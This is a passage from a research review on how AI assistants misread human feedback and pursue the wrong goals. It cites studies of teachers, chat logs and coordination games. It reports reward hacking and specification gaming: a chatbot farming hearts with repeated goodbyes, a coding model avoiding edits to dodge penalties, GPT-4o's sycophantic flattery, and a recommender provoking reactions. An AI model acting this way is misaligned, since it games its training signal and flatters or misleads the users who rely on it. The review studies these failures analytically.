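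The participants' rewards were 69.8% positive on average, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, before the robot, Sophie, was doing much right. Some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from encouragement. An algorithm that treated each reward as an accurate rating would have overestimated its early performance. But a constant surplus of praise does little harm if the learner only has to find out which actions earn more praise.

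People who teach a robot by speaking also mix hints with feedback. *How people talk when teaching a robot* (2008) divides their remarks into direction, given before the robot acts; guidance, given as the robot shows what it intends to do; and feedback, given after it finishes. The same "yes, good" could be guidance or feedback. Similarly, when an assistant shows a plan and then a draft, a user's "looks good" could approve the work or only permit the assistant to continue.

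### Praise as a signal or a prize

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) studies two ways a learner can understand praise. A *reward-maximizing* learner tries to collect praise, while an *action-signalling* learner treats it as evidence of what the teacher wants. The two behave alike in single-step tasks but can behave differently in longer ones.

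The task was to teach a dog to walk along a garden path to a house. The garden was a square of nine tiles, with the dog at the bottom left and the house at the top right. The correct route was two tiles up and then two to the right. If a teacher gives +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one, the dog can walk up, up and right, then cut down through the flowerbeds and return to its starting point. Four of those six moves are correct, including the one that leaves the flowerbeds, and two are wrong, so each loop earns +2. The dog can repeat the loop forever, which gives a reward-maximizing dog a reason never to enter the house.

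In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). One loop of moves earned an average of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave feedback that a reward-maximizing dog could exploit through that loop or another. In a later experiment with a single dog that improved over time, people gradually reduced their rewards for steps along the path but were still giving them after the dog had walked the route perfectly for seven in-game days.

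Teachers in the first experiment also differed widely in what they rewarded and punished. Fifteen rewarded moves that brought the dog closer to the house and punished the rest. Sixteen rewarded any move onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished moves into the flowerbeds. Eight fitted neither pattern. So if a dog walked back along the path, the first group tended to punish it and the second tended to reward it. Misunderstanding the goal explains little of this, since 11 of the 16 in the second group had written before starting that the dog should go to the house.

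This is the strongest evidence in these studies that people who want the same thing can send opposite signals about the same behaviour, and neither habit was unusual. With cover letters, one user might say "nice" only when an edit brings the letter closer to what she wants, while another says it about any edit she finds acceptable. An assistant trained with the first user would take the second's politeness as a request for more edits of that kind.

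Ho and colleagues then let 180 people each train one of six learners, two action-signalling and four reward-maximizing, for ten days of the game. People taught all six to stay on the path about equally well, but only the action-signalling learners regularly went into the house. The others tended to walk around collecting praise. Two further experiments, one with learners that never moved at random and one with learners drawn as children, gave similar results.

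The failure came from the combination of teacher and learner. Simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival at the house, and punished moves into the garden or backwards, taught all six learners. The real participants could have switched to a similar scheme when they saw the dog going in circles, but they praised reward-maximizing learners for steps along the path at least as much as they praised the others. Sophie's teachers had been willing to drop a signal that seemed to have no effect, but redesigning a whole system of rewards is harder, and relying on users to do it would be optimistic.

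The reward-maximizing dogs behaved much like an assistant with a misgeneralized goal, competently keeping to the path while pursuing something no teacher wanted. However, Ho and colleagues built the wrong interpretation of feedback into these dogs, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce it. The action-signalling learners coped well with a varied group of people. If this experiment included both large groups of teachers from the first one, a single interpretation worked well enough for most of them.

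People apparently also interpret others' punishment as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

### How far a remark should reach

Speakers also differ in how widely they mean their words to apply. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked 99 people to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. The guides knew how much each colour and pattern was worth. They could either tell a tourist to take a particular mushroom, such as the spotted red one, or describe the value of one feature, such as spots. Some tourists would visit only the patch that the guide could see, while others would go on to one or three unknown patches alone.

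The guides mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions to those who would visit more. The mushrooms had the same value in either case, so the guides were expressing the same knowledge differently depending on how long they expected the tourist to need it. Of the 99 guides, 96 used both forms.

If the guide is thinking only about the current patch, a listener should infer from "take the spotted red one" that it is the best mushroom there. If the guide is also thinking about later patches, the same words suggest that spots or redness are valuable in general. The researchers tested five artificial listeners on the 2,772 messages and measured how well each would choose mushrooms in future patches. A literal listener scored 0.79. Two that assumed a fixed number of patches scored 0.83 and 0.91. One that knew the true number scored 0.93, and one that inferred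 it from the message scored 0.94.

Oddly, guessing the number of patches worked slightly better than knowing it. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to people not quite following the theory, even when the experimenters controlled what they were told. For example, the theory predicted that guides would exaggerate a feature's value if that helped the tourist choose well, but many preferred to tell the truth.

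These results favour pragmatic readings more than Milli and Dragan's results on teaching by demonstration did. Even the listeners with a fixed assumption did better than the literal one. This is probably because the guides had only a short menu of messages and clear instructions to be helpful, so they had fewer ways to depart from the model. Most users of a chat assistant have no such menu or instructions.

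Assistants already make mistakes in a choice similar to the guides', when they decide whether a request applies once or from then on. When an annotator who judges single replies writes "shorter, please", the request covers only that reply. A user who has worked with an assistant for months may mean it as a standing preference. An assistant that learned only from the annotator will shorten the user's current letter but write the next one at full length, and the user will have to repeat the request. The opposite error is worse, because an assistant that turns every passing remark into a rule will keep applying rules the user never intended.

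### Would one group's habits mislead an assistant about another?

Loftin and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly silence suggests a mistake. If every trainer follows the idealized version of her habit, with inactive trainers silent 90% of the time whatever the dog does, then silence is about 3.5 times as likely after a mistake as after a correct action, averaged over the volunteers' sessions. The ratio for the paid workers' sessions is about 1.6. An assistant that learned the average from one group would give silence the wrong weight with the other, but it would still correctly treat silence as evidence of a mistake.

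Individuals are a bigger problem than groups. Suppose a punishment-focused trainer stays silent three times after the same action. An assistant that had learned the volunteers' average would put the odds at about 42 to one that the action was wrong, when the correct odds are about 230 to one that it was right. An assistant can therefore interpret feedback well on average and still misread a person with the opposite habit. The volunteers did include a few punishment-focused trainers, and an assistant trained on their feedback might learn to recognize another one.

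Some differences in how people signal what they want are large enough to mislead an assistant, but many are not. Extra praise, stray hints and strict marking mostly change how much a signal should count, and an assistant can tolerate much of this variation if it compares each of a person's reactions with that person's others. The dangerous differences reverse a signal's meaning. Ho and colleagues found such a reversal between two groups of nearly equal size, and MacGlashan and colleagues produced one just by changing what people had seen beforehand.

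It is less certain whether whole populations differ this much, because none of these laboratory studies assigned people in different countries the same wish and compared how they expressed it. The earlier test of Persian politeness came closer because it fixed the social situation, but it measured how well people understood a custom, not what feedback they would give an assistant.

The laboratory participants could also respond only through buttons, sliders and menus. People can differ in many more ways in written replies, but these replies can also reveal more about the writer. An assistant may be able to tell from a user's phrasing that her "fine" is reluctant, while the dog in Loftin and colleagues' study could observe only that the trainer had not clicked.

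## Feedback records from deployed assistants

Unlike the dog trainers, the users of a deployed assistant have wishes that nobody has written down. Some of their feedback is explicit, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Much of it is implicit, as when users rephrase a request, correct a mistake, say thanks, undo an edit or leave.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) looked for such feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one turn and kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive. Of these, 77 contained feedback, for a total of 101 cases.

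| What the user did | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Corrected the assistant | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Said it was wrong, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praised or thanked it | "Thank you" | 9 |

Negative feedback outnumbered praise by ten to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a correction may get the user a better answer and thanks won't. Very few of the dog trainers gave feedback mainly about mistakes, but this seems to be normal in chat.

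The table omits users who notice an error and carry on without mentioning it, because a reader can't identify them without knowing where the errors are. An older collection gives some idea of how common they might be. In 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of negative feedback, so users apparently didn't comment on most of the errors.

### How companies train on it

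*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on the heart emoji users can attach to a message. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one, then trained the assistant on that prediction along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions with real users, each on at least a million prompts.

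| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The heart was probably praise for the whole chat, but training treated it as praise for the farewell. As a result, the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which would make it harder for them to detect a misunderstanding.

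But the goodbyes explain little of the gain. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about two of the 28 percentage points. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, and people may simply have liked it.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training with real users avoids the errors a simulated user would introduce. In a test on live traffic, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

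At one point, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which are usually a good sign. It did this because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written. The company noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

### What researchers have learned from chat logs

Researchers usually have a language model find the feedback, and the model misses much of it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 101 passages of feedback by hand in 2024. Their model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched those found by hand. They ran it on the whole collection anyway and obtained 173,859 examples. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later ones. With their improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, still found only 36% of the messages with feedback.

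The instructions also define in advance what feedback means. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), for example, counts a request for clarification as negative if it suggests that the answer failed. The rule is sensible, but a question from a merely curious user can easily be counted as negative too.

In the 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained their largest model on praised responses, and GPT-4 rated it better than the original in 78% of comparisons. In a control experiment, they trained the model on random chats from the same collection, and the figure was 75%. Selecting praised responses therefore added little to the benefit of training on chats from the collection.

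Liu and colleagues used complaints instead. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had criticized, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone, and the researchers trained small models on 20,000 rewritten answers of each kind. These are the scores for one model, Vicuna-7B, with complaints from WildChat:

| Training | MT-Bench (short, human-written questions) | WildBench (longer requests from real users) |
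|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Answers rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the complaints improved the model's answers to short questions but worsened its answers to the longer requests in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already specific, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely. If so, the model learned what one group of users had left out and added it to requests that were already complete. That would be close to the failure this report examines, but Liu and colleagues offer it only as one possible explanation.

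*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that language models used as judges often fail to recognize improvements made with user feedback. Two models revised 1,000 real answers that users had criticized, both with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the stronger model and from 26% to 53% for the weaker one. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, another language model preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker.

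Liu and colleagues' own figures for LMSYS support the same conclusion. Answers written with the complaint beat those written without it 48% of the time when the judge could see the complaint, and 19% of the time when it couldn't.

The fixes on real chats are less certain than they look, because a language model judged whether each revision had done what the complaint asked. This method favours revisions written with the complaint in view, and the model's verdicts agreed poorly with a human check (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a parallel test with errors that the researchers had planted, the kappa was 0.81, and the weaker model again fixed far more errors with feedback (78%) than without (43%). So feedback helps models find real faults, but its value in ordinary chats is harder to measure.

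Even a correctly understood complaint may apply to only one person. In the same 2026 study, a model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should affect answers to everyone who asks the same question. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. An assistant trained on that exchange might start leaving cheese out of the pasta recipes it gives everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) adds that a single message can call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change.

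Some recent methods have the assistant interpret the feedback. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The model then recalculates the probability of each word in its answer with the complaint added to its input, and training reinforces the words that become more likely. No one has to label the complaint as positive or negative, but the training depends on how the model interprets it, so a misreading could reinforce itself.

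### Can anyone tell when a user is dissatisfied?

Researchers need users' own reports to measure how well messages reveal dissatisfaction. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. The English part has 107 conversations and 824 user messages, and 17.8% of the messages came right after such an answer. They tested whether software could pick out these messages, using a measure on which guessing scores 17.8 and perfect detection scores 100.

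The best method scored 33.2. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9 when given only the user's message. Its score fell to 19.9 when it could also see the answer the user was reacting to, perhaps because it mistook changes of subject for annoyance. So a user's next message is weak evidence of whether she was satisfied.

Human readers may not infer users' satisfaction much more reliably than models do. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use inferred satisfaction from the user's next message and labelled it good, bad or unknown, according to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that when people made the same kind of judgement on 149 conversations, their agreement with one another was low (a kappa of 0.13).

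Saito and colleagues also found hints that users express dissatisfaction differently across languages. In English, one method's score rose from 20.0 to 32.8 when it could compare a message with the user's previous one, because a sudden change in style was often a sign of dissatisfaction. The same comparison made almost no difference in Polish or Japanese. Repetition was also an inconsistent sign. A Polish user who sent nearly the same request twice was dissatisfied, but a Japanese user who had to insist that they meant a programme currently on terrestrial television had not marked the answer as dissatisfying.

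These samples are tiny, with 20 Polish conversations, 26 Japanese and six Spanish, so the differences could be due to chance or to the way the researchers collected the data. The differences justify a larger study, but little more. Both studies by Don-Yehiya and colleagues hand-checked only English conversations, so they can't help determine whether the differences are real.

There is better evidence that praise means different things in different groups of users. Many people in the LMSYS collection were testing models, whereas WildChat users mostly wanted help with everyday tasks. Liu and colleagues rated users' requests on qualities such as specificity and complexity. The requests that led to praise scored highest on average in WildChat but lowest in LMSYS, where many were the attempts to break a model's rules described earlier. A company that learned what praise means from one group would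 draw some wrong conclusions about the other.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

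OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

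The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, which it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI may have misread the ratings. People may have pressed thumbs-up to be polite or to show that they agreed, and the training would have counted this as evidence of a good answer. Alternatively, OpenAI may have been right that a thumbs-up meant people liked the answer, and its mistake may have been to reward answers for being liked.

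The published evidence favours the second explanation. OpenAI's trials track side-by-side choices and patterns of use as well as thumbs-up ratings, and the company reports that the overall result was positive. If thumbs-up ratings had been a poor guide to what people liked, the other measures should have disagreed with them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

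Ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could lead users to believe falsehoods, or to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the assistant. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received more thumbs-up than average. This suggests that people can sincerely like answers that don't serve them well, though the study can't show that these users were wrong to approve.

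The case for the second explanation isn't conclusive. OpenAI hasn't published how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes, or what users meant by them. It also wrote in its account that it must "interpret that feedback correctly", which sounds more like the first explanation. Asking people why they pressed thumbs-up, once on the same day and again a month later, could settle the question. The company misread them if they hadn't liked the answer even at the time. If they liked it then but later regretted it, the company understood the rating but rewarded the wrong thing.

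Under either explanation, the training itself rewarded agreeable answers too much. The update, like Meta's goodbyes, is therefore better described as specification gaming than as goal misgeneralization.

### What the logs leave out

The woman who thanked her assistant and then pasted her own paragraph back in would appear in a chat log as a satisfied user, because a chat company usually can't see what users do after the last message. Cursor might have caught the mistake, because it can track whether an edit stays in the user's files.

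*UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses past conversations to tailor a model to each user, acknowledges this gap. It treats satisfaction as existing only in the user's judgement, which no algorithm can observe. It assumes that the answer after a user's feedback satisfies them better on average, but not always, because the model may misunderstand, the user's goal may change, or the message may just move on to the next part of the task.

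Regret is especially hard to detect. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages written by Claude to someone close to them and then came back to say things like "it wasn't me", but they could detect this regret only when the user expressed it in the same conversation. Most users who had acted on false beliefs endorsed by the assistant still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to complain. The ratings are also biased because they come only from people who choose to give them.

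Chat logs are a poor place to look for misread feedback, because a misreading shows up only if the user notices it and objects in a way that someone else recognizes as an objection. A user who says "fine" when she wants changes doesn't reliably do either. Few complaints may mean that an assistant rarely misreads people, or that it mostly misreads people who don't complain.

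## Tests of remedies

When chat logs don't settle the question, researchers can change how an assistant learns to read people and check whether the failure goes away. If it does, and nothing else has changed, the way the assistant read people probably caused the failure. Most experiments, however, change several things at once and report only a total score, which makes the cause hard to isolate. For instance, Suh and colleagues' gain from more realistic simulated users may have come partly from better style.

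### Training with many partners

Woodward and colleagues suggested that an assistant would be less likely to learn a private code if it trained with many partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in Overcooked in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents, each with copies of itself and from a different random starting point, so that the agents could settle on different habits. For example, two cooks who meet head-on can pass on either side, as long as they agree which. The researchers saved each agent at the start, middle and end of its training, which gave 96 partners of varying skill, and then trained a new agent with all of them. These partners were no longer learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

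In a study, 114 people scored significantly higher when teamed with this agent than with agents that had trained with copies of themselves, with a population that learned together, or with a program that imitated human play. They also preferred it to the others. Carroll and colleagues had seen self-trained agents use only one of two pots. The new agent chose its favourite pot 55.5% of the time, close to the rate for people.

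When the less skilled partners were removed from training, the agent and a program imitating human play made 4.7 deliveries per game, down from 10.6, even though the agent still trained with 32 experts that had learned separately. The number of partners is therefore a poor measure of whether a population covers what real people do.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained a model on recorded games to summarize each player's style, then used it to generate new partners for training. In one kitchen, where players could make onion or tomato soup, people scored 88 with an agent trained on generated partners and 64 with one trained directly on the population the model had learned from. But another population contained no players who used tomatoes. The model trained on it didn't generate any either, and the resulting agent did badly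 with people. The Bayesian account predicts this result when a habit is missing from training.

More varied training partners don't always help. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Overcooked with an unusually diverse population, and the agents coordinated worse with new partners. Populations were more useful if they led the agent to learn to model its partner. *PopGen* (2026) found that diversity did help, although the gains levelled off beyond four partners. The kind of diversity may explain the difference. The agent in *PopGen* learned to do whichever job its partner wasn't doing, fetching onions or serving soup, whereas a partner that merely moves oddly may teach an agent very little.

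An agent can also score well on average but badly with particular partners. In *PopGen*, an agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues scored zero with its worst unfamiliar partner in Overcooked. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that agents trained this way also do worse when the new partners are generated by a different procedure. Its own simulated partners have human limits on perception and movement. They behave roughly like real players but vary less, and the study with people is still to come.

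A game in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* comes a little closer to testing whether an agent can infer what someone wants, because two players score only if they both go to the same one of two places. Agents trained with copies of themselves in many layouts coped with new layouts, but when the partner was also new, they did about half as well as an agent that had also trained with varied partners. In Overcooked, the agent trained with both kinds of variety scored highest with people, who also rated it the most adaptable.

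Together these studies are strong evidence that training with a suitable population of partners makes agents overfit less to their partners, and that the benefit extends to working with real people. Like the earlier Overcooked results, they provide much less evidence about misread wishes. Strouse and colleagues note that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't produce agents that infer preferences in general. A more relevant test would train a fruit-game assistant with many principals and count how often it collects the wrong fruit with new people.

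### Inferring the wish and the habit together

An assistant that has encountered many kinds of people still has to work out which kind it is dealing with. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) presented an agent that estimates its partner's strategy as they play. In a study with data from 119 people, it scored significantly higher than an agent trained with invented partners and one trained to respond well to a whole population.

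With feedback, the assistant has to infer the user's wish and her signalling habit at once. Take the indirect user from the worked example, who has now said "fine" three times. Suppose the assistant gives a 10% chance that a user has her habit and a 90% chance that the user speaks like its training partners. There are four possibilities, with these weights:

- plain and satisfied: 0.9 × 0.8³ = 0.4608
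- plain and wants changes: 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009
- indirect and satisfied: 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125
- indirect and wants changes: 0.1 × 0.7³ = 0.0343

The two satisfied cases make up 93.1% of the total, compared with 99.8% for an assistant with a fixed reading, so the 10% allowance has made only a modest difference so far. Now suppose the user rewrites the draft where the assistant can see it. Users of either type do this with probability 0.05 if they are satisfied and 0.6 if they aren't.

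| Evidence so far | Fixed reading: belief she is satisfied | Joint inference: belief she is satisfied | Joint inference: belief she is indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Three "fine"s | 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.092 |
| She rewrites the draft | 0.977 | 0.528 | 0.473 |
| She rewrites the next one too | 0.780 | 0.085 | 0.893 |
| She says "fine" again | 0.966 | 0.097 | 0.901 |

The rewrite changes how the assistant interprets her earlier replies as well as what it thinks she wants now. If she wants changes but has said "fine" three times, she is almost certainly indirect. By the last row, another "fine" hardly affects the joint inference but restores most of the other assistant's confidence. An assistant with the same 10% allowance would need about 75 of her ordinary replies, without any rewrites, to become as doubtful as it is after the first rewrite.

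This works only if the assistant considers her habit possible and already interprets some other signal correctly, which in this case is her rewriting. If she rewrote in a separate window, as the woman with the cover letter did, the assistant would remain 93% sure.

Joint inference worked in two experiments described earlier, in which a virtual dog learned what its trainer's silence meant and listeners inferred how far ahead a mushroom guide was thinking. In a further test, Sumers and colleagues let the listeners also learn by trying mushrooms. Over 25 choices, the listeners fell short of the best possible total by 12.14 points without a guide, 10.23 with a literal reading of the guide and 9.55 with joint inference. A listener that was told how far ahead the guide was thinking did slightly better, at 9.42, probably because it had less to be uncertain about. But all the listeners knew what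 the guide's words meant, whereas the meaning of "fine" is in doubt.

### Learning a person's style from known cases

In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) taught a system to interpret individual people's corrections. Participants watched a simulated car and turned a steering wheel to show what it should have done. Some turned too far or not far enough, and some reacted late. First, 76 people corrected recorded drives for which the researchers had computed the right steering. A neural network learned to summarize each person's style and convert their corrections into better ones. Then 42 new people corrected the same recordings so that the network could learn their styles. They also taught the car to reach an orange ball without hitting anything.

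The network improved the new people's corrections on the recorded drives by 37.6%. The car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as a car that took corrections at face value, and the advantage was larger for people who reacted late. Every participant taught both cars the same task, so this is good evidence that interpreting the corrections made the difference. But a car that takes late corrections at face value mostly crashes or misses the ball, which is a loss of competence, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would stop a capable assistant from pursuing the wrong goal.

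Schrum and colleagues assume that a person's style stays constant, though they expect it to change over a longer period. Their method also needs cases with known answers, which are easy to compute for steering but not for matters of taste. A company could perhaps show new users a few drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong employer's name, and learn how each person points out a mistake. But people might be blunter about a planted mistake than about an assistant's real attempt.

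### Signals with unknown meanings

An assistant could also start without assuming what a signal means. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) considers a robot that can detect when someone points but doesn't know which action the gesture stands for. The robot also receives a separate evaluation of its work, such as a reward, which it can use to check its guesses.

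In *interaction-grounded learning*, the system learns without a separate evaluation. It sees only feedback and has to discover which feedback means that the user is satisfied. Early versions assumed that all users express satisfaction in the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption for systems that recommend news or pictures. Its method uses a user's reaction to predict which item she has just seen.

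In an invented example, an assistant edits a user's letters in ten styles, using each equally often. The user likes one style and is indifferent to the rest, and she says "okay then" when she is pleased and "fine" when she is indifferent. After an "okay then", the assistant can be certain which style she saw. After a "fine", the probability of each of the other nine styles rises only from 10% to 11%. The method treats a reaction as a sign of a real opinion if it more than doubles the probability of the style shown, so it picks out "okay then". For a user who used the two phrases the other way round, it would pick out "fine".

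Maghakian and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated users and 100 words. Half the users gave every word the opposite meaning from the other half. The method cleanly separated the two groups of users and the two groups of words without seeing whether anyone was satisfied. This is direct evidence that a system can learn reversed signals. The setup made this easier because the right answer depended on the task and not on the user, so everyone in effect wanted the same thing.

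The simplest version of the method can't tell a strong dislike from a strong like, which proved a serious weakness on real data. On data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, it raised dislikes by 34% and lowered likes by 5% compared with the company's existing system. It had learned to provoke reactions, which it treated as approval. A second version also allows for dissatisfaction and starts with some feedback known to be negative. It did about as well as the existing system. The paper's discussion says it did better, but the error ranges for clicks, likes and dislikes all include no change.

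The method's assumptions also fit chat poorly. It assumes that a user expresses satisfaction in the same way about everything, and that she would be indifferent to most items if the system chose at random. Its derivation also assumes that each reaction from a given user always reflects the same opinion. The indirect user violates this assumption because she says "fine" both when she is satisfied and when she isn't. An assistant that always edits letters in the same way would learn nothing from her reactions, since they can't help it guess which style she saw.

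Some such assumption is unavoidable, because without one the feedback could mean anything. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gives the first procedures that provably approach the best achievable results over time when users signal differently. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the guarantees to tasks with several steps, but only when feedback comes at the end. It leaves feedback during a task to future work, and most of the feedback users give a chat assistant is of this kind.

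### Asking for help

An assistant that isn't sure what a user wants can ask. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. When the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained with the coin in varied places, chose the first agent's next move. The researchers used 1,000 levels to test several rules for when the agent should ask.

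Help improved the results under every rule for when to ask. When the agent asked because it was unsure what to do, it usually did so at the far right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as asking when a program detected an unusual scene.

To find out what went wrong, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The first received the game's images and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was there and never when it wasn't. The second received only the agent's internal representation of the scene and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was there and 13.4% when it wasn't. The agent apparently didn't represent the coin at all, since training had never required it to. Similarly, an assistant trained only with plain speakers may not track how its users speak,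 unless it learned to do so from ordinary text.

A coin in the middle of a level is at least a visible change, whereas a search for unusual inputs would pass over a familiar "fine". The assistant's own confidence is no better as a guide. Suppose an assistant should ask whenever

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is its belief that the user is satisfied, L is the cost of another unwanted edit, c is the cost of bothering her with a question, and her answer would settle the matter. After three "fine"s, an assistant with a fixed reading asks only if an unwanted edit is more than 513 times as bad as a question. The assistant that allows a 10% chance of an indirect user asks if it is more than about 14 times as bad. Asking therefore works best alongside joint inference.

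The assistant must also interpret the answer correctly. The agent in CoinRun simply carried out the move it received, but a user who is asked whether she likes an edit may say it's fine out of politeness. Showing her the old and new paragraphs and asking which she would send would work better, because a polite answer to that question is more likely to be honest. The success of random asking suggests doing this occasionally even when the assistant detects no need to.

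### Helping without inferring a goal

Perhaps an assistant could avoid misreading people's goals by not inferring them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's *empowerment*, which is how much her actions affect what happens later. It measures this as the average of

log [ P(future state | current state, her action) / P(future state | current state) ]

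The value is zero if her two options lead to the same result, and high if they reliably lead to different results. An assistant that moves an obstacle out of her way raises the value, even if it doesn't know where she wants to go.

The paper tested the method in Overcooked with a program that imitated human play:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
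| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the third kitchen, the assistant that inferred a reward did much worse than one that acted at random, so a bad inference can be worse than none. But the experiments tested only one method of inference and involved no real people.

The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the person's average reward. The average is over goals spread evenly across all possible outcomes, but people's actual goals aren't spread evenly. For example, few of the letters someone could write are ones anyone would want to send. The paper acknowledges that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. For example, having a child leaves a couple with fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for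 that reason.

Another difficulty is that a user's words in a chat change the letter only through the assistant's response, whereas carrying an onion to a pot in a kitchen has an effect whether or not the assistant understands it. The user's measured influence would be just as high if "fine" reliably deleted her best paragraph and "no" reliably kept it. She might learn to use such a code, but she probably wouldn't consider it helpful. The idea may be more useful as a reason to keep old versions and make edits easy to undo, which limits the harm from a misreading but doesn't correct the misreading itself.

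### Training on cases that separate rival goals

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal because its training levels did not distinguish it from the right one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how to find and use levels that do. In one of their games, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. A level with the cheese elsewhere distinguishes the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner.

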